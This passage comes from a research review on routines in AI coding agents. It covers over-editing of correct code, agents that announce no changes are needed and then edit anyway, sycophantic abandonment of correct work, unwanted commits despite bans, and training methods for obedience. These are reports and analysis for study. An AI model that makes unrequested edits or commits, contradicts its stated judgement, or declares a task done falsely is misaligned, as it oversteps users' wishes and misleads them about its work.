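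A general tendency to edit also doesn't explain the results on broken code, which an agent with that tendency should have patched too. Gloaguen and colleagues gave the agents 150 tasks in which a weaker model had tried and failed to fix the code. With only the bug report, Sonnet 4.6 left the code alone in 70.7% of these cases and GPT-5.4 mini in 77.3%, more often than when the code was correct, though the rates are not directly comparable because these tasks were harder on average. Results were worse with the prompt that allowed agents to decline, and GPT-5.4 mini edited the code in only 6.4% of cases.

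Other studies suggest that the bias depends on the model and the kind of work. In *DoGBench* (2026), agents decide whether a project's documentation needs an update. Among 35 cases that needed none, GPT-5.6 Sol left the documentation alone in 48.6% and GLM 5.2 in 82.9%. When fixing a real bug, agents don't seem to write much more unnecessary code than people do. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) found that 88.7% of the code that agents changed outside test files was needed, compared with 86.4% for human developers on the same tasks.

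To turn FixedBench into a proper contingency test, researchers could tell the agent at the start that the latest commit fixes the bug and that any further edit will delay a release. They would count only edits made after that, and run the same tasks on checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning. The test would still measure only whether the agent produces a patch, which is the whole purpose of the task, so the results might not apply to a closing step such as a commit.

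### Editing after announcing a stop

In *Your Wish Is My Commit*, Jiang, Sabouri and colleagues (2026) looked for cases in which an agent says that the code needs no more work but edits it anyway. They used 50 short algorithm programs and ten larger student projects, chosen because they were already fairly clean. For each one, a simulated developer asked an agent to refactor the code, meaning to tidy it without changing what it does, and repeated the request for ten turns without saying what to change or why. Across five models and 3,000 turns, the agent left the code alone in only 454 turns.

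Most of the measured improvement in code quality came in the first turn, but the models kept editing. GPT-5.4 never stopped within ten turns on any of the algorithm programs, and changed about 31 times as many lines as the programs originally contained. Claude Opus 4.8 first stopped after about three turns on average, but resumed when the developer asked again and changed more lines after its first stop than any other model did.

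Jiang and colleagues also calculated how often a turn contained an edit even though the agent had written that it was declining, that the code was already good enough, or that it needed a concrete goal. On the algorithm programs, the rate was 36.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 24.3% for Opus 4.8, 16.0% for GPT-5.4 and 4.0% for the other two GPT models. On the student projects, it was 71.7% for Opus 4.8. A low rate isn't evidence of restraint, because a model that seldom says it is stopping has few chances to contradict itself.

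The method of finding these announcements makes the figures hard to trust. A program searched the agent's reasoning and its reply for certain phrases, and it flagged 430 of the 454 turns without edits. Its precision was 0.72, which means that it also flagged about 167 turns with edits:

430 / 0.72 ≈ 597, and 597 − 430 = 167

Jiang and colleagues count those 167 turns as the program's mistakes when they assess its accuracy, but as contradictions when they calculate how often agents contradicted themselves. These can't both be right for every turn, and someone would have to read the messages to find out how many belong in each group. An agent might also finish an edit and then write that no further refactoring is needed, which would not be a contradiction. The 71.7% figure comes from only ten projects, so a few misread messages could change it considerably.

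Another, more ordinary reason for the edits is that the user kept asking for them. Jiang and colleagues interpret the behaviour as sycophancy, or excessive willingness to please the user. *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (Bui, 2026) gives some reason to think that such pressure matters. In one test, five Gemini models reviewed code patches and then received mistaken criticism. They abandoned correct work in 8.9% to 28.4% of cases, but almost never did so if they had written down what they had checked and how confident they were before reading the criticism. Writing the same record afterwards helped very little. A mistaken complaint is a stronger challenge than another request to refactor, but in both cases the agent may set aside its own judgement to satisfy the user.

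The refactoring experiment partly resembles devaluation, because further edits improve the code less and less. But an edit is also likely to satisfy the user, and that outcome keeps its value as long as the user asks for more. To remove that value too, the experimenter could have the user say that the project is over and nobody will run or read the code again, while still asking for refactoring at each turn. Each edit would also need a downside, as in the test with commits.

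### Whether this resembles an action slip

People sometimes follow a familiar routine when they intend to do something else. For example, someone might drive towards the office on a day off. Psychologists call this an action slip. An agent that writes "no changes are needed" and then makes a change looks similar, since its action contradicts its stated judgement.

The comparison holds only if the agent's statement came before the edit and expressed a decision that was still in force when it edited. The published rates don't show either. The cases also differ because nobody asked the driver to go to the office, whereas the agent received a request to edit on every turn. A closer human parallel might be an employee who thinks a task is pointless, says so, and does it because the boss insists.

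If the edits were slips caused by too little attention, more reasoning should reduce them. Jiang and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 on one program at five levels of reasoning effort, with ten runs at each level. The model kept editing at every level, and it removed or rebuilt its own earlier work more often as effort increased. This is some evidence against the comparison with slips, but GPT-5.5 was one of the models that contradicted themselves least, and the result may not apply to Opus 4.8.

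Researchers could get a better answer from the harness's record, which preserves the order of messages and tool calls. They could select turns in which the agent clearly decided against an edit and continue the session from that point many times. In half the continuations, the user would withdraw the request to refactor. If the agent then stopped making the edits, it had probably been complying with the user. If it kept making them without a new request or a newly discovered fault, the behaviour would look much more like a slip.

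## How far prompts and further training change an agent's routine

How easily a routine can be changed depends partly on where it is stored. A routine in the model's weights returns in each new session because the weights stay the same. An agent can also pick up a routine during a session from the record of its earlier actions. That routine should disappear in a new session unless something carries it over, such as a memory file or a project history full of the agent's own commits.

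An experimenter can test which kind of routine caused an unwanted commit by giving the agent the same task under two conditions. One is a new session with a clean copy of the repository, and the other is the end of a session in which the agent has already made several commits at the user's request. If the agent commits equally often in both, the session record isn't the cause. If it commits only in the longer session, it may be repeating its earlier actions or treating the earlier requests as standing permission.

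### Tendencies that survive a new session

*AGENTHABIT* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured how 18 models go about 86 everyday tasks that can reasonably be handled in several ways. None of the tasks was chosen to test coding. When asked how to limit a child's tablet use, for example, Claude asked about the device, while GPT gave instructions for several devices without asking.

Each model did every task three times, always with the same system prompt and tools, while another model played the user. A language model then labelled each of the 4,644 sessions on 23 behavioural axes. One axis is when the agent asks the user questions (before its first answer, after it, both or never). A model's profile is how often its sessions received each label on the 23 axes.

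To test whether these profiles depend on the tasks, Song and colleagues built one model's profile from a random sample of tasks and compared it with every model's profile from the remaining tasks. With 10% of the tasks in the sample, the closest match was the same model 80.21% of the time, compared with about 6% for guessing. With half the tasks, it was the same model 89.86% of the time. The models had the same instructions and tools and started each session afresh, so most of the differences between their profiles must come from the models.

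The models had limited knowledge of their own tendencies. Song and colleagues gave 14 of them a multiple-choice questionnaire about their typical behaviour, and the answers matched the models' most common behaviour on 50.9% of the axes, compared with 33.3% for random answers. Counting a coding agent's commits is therefore a more reliable way to find out whether it usually commits than asking it.

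A stable profile is not yet a habit in Schulz and Scheuber's sense, because nobody tested whether these behaviours continue when their outcome is made worthless. Claude models, for example, tended to end an answer by suggesting several concrete next steps. They may do this because users find the suggestions helpful, or because finishing an answer triggers it. An experimenter could tell the model that the user has finished the project and will pay for every extra line, then see whether the suggestions stop.

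### What one added instruction changed

Song and colleagues also tried to change the profiles of two open Google models, Gemma 4 31B and Gemma 4 12B. For each axis, they added one system prompt instruction asking for the behaviour the model showed least often. These were against-prior rules, like those Huang and colleagues identified for coding agents. On average, the requested behaviour rose from 3.6% to 23.0% of sessions in the larger model and from 3.3% to 21.5% in the smaller one.

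The table gives the rates for nine of the axes, before and after the instruction.

| Requested behaviour | Gemma 4 31B | Gemma 4 12B |
|---|---|---|
| Discuss a different topic from the one requested | 1.9% to 100.0% | 4.4% to 98.8% |
| Use emoji or ornamental symbols throughout | 16.5% to 98.4% | 3.2% to 96.5% |
| Ask questions both before and after the first answer | 6.3% to 52.7% | 6.1% to 61.6% |
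| End with only a general offer of help | 0.3% to 45.0% | 0.5% to 22.9% |
| Search the web only after the first answer | 4.3% to 37.2% | 4.7% to 28.3% |
| Leave out parts that depend on missing information | 1.6% to 11.6% | 1.6% to 1.6% |
| Run code only after the first answer | 5.8% to 8.5% | 4.3% to 7.4% |
| Cite sources throughout | 4.1% to 6.6% | 3.2% to 8.5% |
| Use code mainly to check a finished answer | 0.4% to 1.2% | 0.6% to 1.9% |

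The averages make prompting look more effective than it was on most axes. In the larger model, the first two rows account for 40% of the total increase over all 23 axes, and the median increase was only 5.8 percentage points. Instructions that worked well on one model tended to work well on the other (correlation 0.91). The few extreme axes are partly responsible for that high correlation, since the rank correlation was 0.69.

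A behaviour that hardly changes doesn't necessarily reflect a strong routine. Some behaviours need an opportunity, such as a user reply after the first answer. This can't fully explain why the larger model so rarely waited until after the first answer to use code. Waiting until then to search needs the same opportunity, and the model did that in 37.2% of sessions on the same tasks. Perhaps fewer follow-ups called for code than for a search. Some behaviours also take more skill than others. For example, checking an answer with code is harder than adding emoji. Reluctance to be unhelpful is a weaker explanation, since both models abandoned the user's topic almost every time they were told to.

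The experiments also used only one wording of the rule for each behaviour, and wording alone can greatly change compliance. Both models are far from the strongest available, so a leading coding agent might respond much more. The experiments measure obedience, not whether a model would drop a behaviour after learning that it had become useless.

### Fine-tuning on another model's sessions

Prompting leaves the weights unchanged, so Song and colleagues also trained the smaller Gemma model on sessions by Claude Opus 5, whose profile was the furthest from Gemma's. One copy of Gemma learned to imitate 258 Opus sessions. Another learned by direct preference optimisation, which raises the probability of preferred sessions (here, Opus's) relative to rejected ones (Gemma's own on the same tasks).

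The similarity of two profiles is 1 minus the average share of labels that would have to change to make them match. On 17 new tasks, Gemma's similarity to Opus was 0.604 before training, 0.601 after imitation and 0.607 after preference training. Neither change was statistically significant, and the confidence intervals suggest that neither method closed more than about a tenth of the distance to Opus. Some axes moved towards Opus and others away from it, but none of these changes remained significant after correction for the number of axes.

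The training was light, however. It used 27 updates for imitation and 75 for preference training, and changed only a small set of added weights. Developers of coding agents use far more data; Luo and colleagues, for example, used 8,000 sessions. Reinforcement learning also led Du and colleagues' agent to reread edited files in nearly every attempt. The Gemma result therefore shows that a few hundred examples may not be enough to replace a model's routines, but it doesn't rule out doing so with more training.

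### Routines that form within a session

Ye's set-shifting test is about routines of the other kind. It adapts a psychological test in which people sort cards by a rule that changes without notice. In the main version, an agent schedules meetings over 90 turns with three groups of tools that do the same job, but only one group works at a time. The working group changes without warning after turn 15 and can change again after turns 40 and 65. Tools from the other two groups return a bare failure message.

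Ye scores each period after a change by *s*, the share of the agent's calls to the three groups that went to the working one. The accuracy for the whole session is the product of these shares:

Φ = *s*₁ × *s*₂ × … × *s*ₖ

An agent that sends half its calls to the working group after each of two changes scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If it does the same after a third change, its score falls to 0.125, even though it adapted equally well each time. An agent that adapts perfectly to two changes but not at all to the third scores 0.

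An agent can score low and still complete most of its tasks. GPT-5.5 averaged only 0.14, mainly because it called tools from other groups alongside the working ones. It still completed 87% of the tasks when the working group changed for the second time, to one that had never worked before.

Ye then added a short policy to the system prompt, instructing the agent to keep using the tool that had last succeeded, to "switch immediately to a different tool group the moment it fails", and to avoid mixing groups in one turn. The last column of the table shows how often the agent did not use the working group at all after that group changed to one that had never worked before.

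| Model | Φ without the policy | Φ with the policy | Turns without the working group |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.14 | 0.86 | 18% to 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.38 | 0.74 | 36% to 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 0.25 | 0.32 | 61% to 52% |
| MiMo-v2.5 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 34% to 44% |

Much of GPT-5.5's improvement probably came from the instruction not to mix groups, since mixing had kept its score low. DeepSeek's improvement is clearer evidence that an instruction can break a routine. In one session without the policy, it settled on the first group at the start and kept using it through two changes. At turn 41, it noted "All failed", took some meeting times from a supporting tool and declared the task done. In a session with the policy, it tried all three groups at turn 41, found the one that worked and used only that group from then on.

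The policy hardly helped the other two models. These two also scored lowest on a general index of capability, but four models are too few to establish a link. Comparing these results with the Gemma results can't show whether session routines are easier to change than stored ones, because the models, tasks and instructions were all different.

Telling the agents about the failure helped less than the policy did. In a small follow-up, Ye changed the failure message to say that the tool was temporarily unavailable, and accuracy barely changed, going from 0.06 to 0.05 for GPT-5.5 and from 0.36 to 0.34 for DeepSeek. An action that continues after it stops working, but ends when an instruction forbids it, looks like a habit that a ban can suppress. But the new message also suggested that the tool might soon work again, and a failed call carried no penalty, so trying again could have been reasonable.

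The test also shows that a model's weights can contribute to a routine it forms within a session. DeepSeek settled on different groups in different sessions, so the choice of group came from the session. Its tendency to settle early on a single group was much more consistent, as was GPT-5.5's tendency to use several. Both tendencies appeared again when Ye ran the scheduling tasks in pi, a coding-agent harness. Starting a new session would remove the particular routine, but the agent might soon form another.

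### Tasks that differ only in whether the step is wanted

A prompt has to be present in every session, and sometimes repeated, as with the plan reminders that Liu and colleagues tested. Training could make the change last. The most direct repair follows from the earlier formula for an agent's tendency to commit,

*z* = *a* + *b* × *F*

where *a* is the general tendency, *F* is 1 when a ban applies, and *b* is the weight of the ban. Since *b* changes only if some training tasks contain a ban, the repair is to train on pairs of tasks that are identical except that one of them forbids the commit.

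Suppose training starts where the earlier example ended, with *a* = 4 and *b* = −3. The agent commits in 98% of ordinary sessions and in 73% of those with a ban. Its fix is correct two thirds of the time. In the ordinary task, only a correct, committed fix earns the reward, and in the other task only a correct, uncommitted one does. The average push on *z* from each task is then

ordinary: 0.018 × (2/3 − 0) / 0.475 = +0.02

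with a ban: 0.197 × (0 − 2/3) / 0.384 = −0.34

Both pushes act on *a*, but only the second acts on *b*. With a step size of 1, *a* becomes 3.68 and *b* becomes −3.34. The agent now commits in 58% of sessions with a ban and about 98% of ordinary ones. The push would be much weaker if the agent almost always committed despite the ban, because there would be few obedient attempts to reward. Developers might then have to start with worked examples of obedience. They would also need to check for side effects, since the experiments on first tokens showed that training on format can reduce how many problems a model can solve.

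Training pairs that differ in whether an action is banned teach the agent to obey the ban. The agent could learn a more selective routine, committing whenever the tests pass unless it reads "do not commit", and still ignore whether a commit is useful. To make the action depend on its outcome, the pairs should differ in a fact, such as whether anyone will read the branch's history, as in the devaluation test. The final test should use facts and closing steps that did not appear in training.

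*AgentAbstain* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use tools, gives examples of such pairs, with acting right in one task and wrong in the other. An agent gets credit only if it handles both correctly, so one that always acts scores 0%. An agent that acts at random with probability *q* succeeds on a pair with probability *q*(1 − *q*), which is at most 25%. A training reward could use the same rule, though GRPO would then have to compare pairs of attempts instead of single ones.

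No published experiment appears to train a coding agent on pairs of examples that differ only in whether a commit is wanted, though some training comes close. Mehta and colleagues gave no reward to attempts that broke protected behaviour in the software. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) describes office tasks in a simulated company, where the agent uses services such as mail and calendars, and an unrequested side effect reduces the reward to zero or below. But in the same project's coding tasks, the reward depends only on hidden tests, so an unwanted commit would not lower the reward as long as the tests still passed.

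Blocking commits in the harness prevents an agent from making them, but it doesn't show how often the agent still tries unless the harness also records the attempts. During training in *SWE-Master* (2026), when the agent tried commands such as "git log", which can reveal the solution to a task, the environment returned a warning that they were prohibited. Counting those warnings throughout training would show whether the agent was learning to stop trying.

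### Rewards for obeying stated constraints

Developers can also reward models for following many different instructions and hope that this carries over to workflow rules. *VERIF* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2025) trained two models on about 22,000 requests with an average of 6.2 constraints each. Code checked the length, format and keywords of each response, and a reasoning model judged the other constraints, such as style. Each check scored the response 1 if it met all the constraints that check covered and 0 otherwise, and the reward was the average of the two scores.

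Training with GRPO raised one model's IFEval score from 68.4% to 84.5% and the other's from 59.9% to 75.6%. All the training requests were in English and needed a single response, but both models also improved at longer conversations and at following system prompts. On a test of system prompts, the first model's score rose from 33.2% to 54.7%. Its mathematics and general language scores mostly held steady or improved. This is good evidence that practice with some constraints helps with others, at least in text. Peng and colleagues did not test coding agents.

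A ban on commits would suit this method because a script can check it by comparing the repository's history before and after the session. But if the reward averaged test results with obedience, an attempt that fixed the bug but made a commit would score 0.5, the same as one that obeyed the ban and fixed nothing. If the reward multiplied them, both would score 0, and only an attempt that fixed the bug without committing would be rewarded.

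Rewarding an agent for following a rule is harder when a judge has to decide whether the agent followed it. *Skill-RM* (2026) found that training results depended on how the judge used its evidence as well as on what evidence it had. A rule such as "commit only when the work is finished" would have this problem, since somebody has to decide what counts as finished.

*Rufus-Air* (2026) is more relevant to coding agents because its instruction-following stage came after reinforcement learning on code. That stage raised the model's IFEval score from 90.5% to 94.5% and its IFBench score from 63.8% to 77.8%. Both test written responses, not long agent sessions. Some of the training rewarded the model for following the system prompt when the user challenged it. If a vendor uses the system prompt to tell an agent to commit its changes, this training could make the agent less likely to obey a user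 who tells it not to.

*Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) states that reinforcement learning without examples of instruction following tends to make a model stop obeying its system prompt. To prevent this in its own coding agents, Poolside added generated rules, such as restrictions on tools or output formats, to the system prompts of coding tasks. It then trained the model to imitate sessions that solved the task and obeyed the rules. On a version of SWE-bench Verified with similar rules, Poolside tracked how often the model followed the rules and how often it fixed the bug, and used the results to improve both.

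This is the most direct evidence that developers can train coding agents to follow extra rules without losing coding ability, but the report gives no figures for rule-following. It also doesn't show how much rule-following survived the later reinforcement learning, where the reward for repository tasks came from tests and didn't include following such rules. That reward could even encourage needless steps, because an agent lost 0.1 if it stopped before making a minimum number of tool calls. The developers wanted to discourage agents from giving up early, but the penalty would also apply to an agent that correctly saw there was nothing to do.

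### Training in several harnesses

A routine may also depend on the harness in which the agent learned it. According to *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026), a model trained in a single harness can come to rely on that harness's cues about when to reflect and when to stop. KAT-Coder-V2.5's developers therefore used several harnesses during reinforcement learning, including Claude Code and OpenHands. If the development version that Du and colleagues tested was trained the same way, using several harnesses was not enough to make its gains in Claude Code carry over to OpenHands.

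Bai, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, compared training in one harness with training in many. They made three versions each of the system prompt, tools, tool output, context handling and prescribed workflow, which gives 3⁵ = 243 possible harnesses. They trained on 18 of these, chosen so that every pair of versions from different components appeared equally often. The control model trained for the same number of steps in one harness.

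With GRPO, increasing the number of training harnesses from one to eighteen raised the average score across unseen harnesses from 29.8 to 39.0 for a 4-billion-parameter model and from 37.3 to 42.8 for a 30-billion-parameter model. The larger model did about as well as its control in the harness the control was trained on, so the added variety barely reduced its performance there. Training on all 243 harnesses for the same number of steps worked less well than training on the selected 18.

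Following the prescribed workflow was one of the abilities that improved most. This is encouraging because the same task could come with different procedures, and a fixed routine would not suit them all. But the training used general office and file tasks, and only some of the test tasks involved coding. Bai and colleagues also varied five parts of the harness together, so the improvement may not have come from varying the workflow.

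The results for coding agents are less promising. In *Multi-Harness Reinforcement Learning for Coding Agents*, Le, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on recorded sessions from four harnesses. Its success rate on SWE-bench Verified in those harnesses rose by an estimated 0.48 or 0.77 percentage points, depending on how they compared the rewards. Neither version improved significantly in a fifth harness not used in training. The study had no control model trained in a single harness, so we can't tell how much the variety of harnesses contributed. The model also solved fewer than one task in ten, so the results are weak evidence about stronger agents.

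Le and colleagues also measured how often the agent searched, edited, tested or took other kinds of action, and compared these frequencies on a scale from 0 bits (identical behaviour) to 1 bit (no overlap). For this model, the harness affected the overall routine far more than this training did. Switching harnesses changed the model's behaviour by 0.17 to 0.35 bits, while reinforcement learning changed it by less than 0.003 bits in any one harness.

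But such a measure can make an important closing step look trivial. Suppose an agent takes 50 actions per session, and training makes it end every session with a commit, which it never did before. This changes only 2% of its actions, and the distance is about 0.01 bits, a small fraction of the effect of switching harnesses. Yet every user who wanted to review uncommitted changes would find them already committed. Researchers who train agents in varied harnesses should therefore count such steps separately, both when the instructions ask for them and when they don't.
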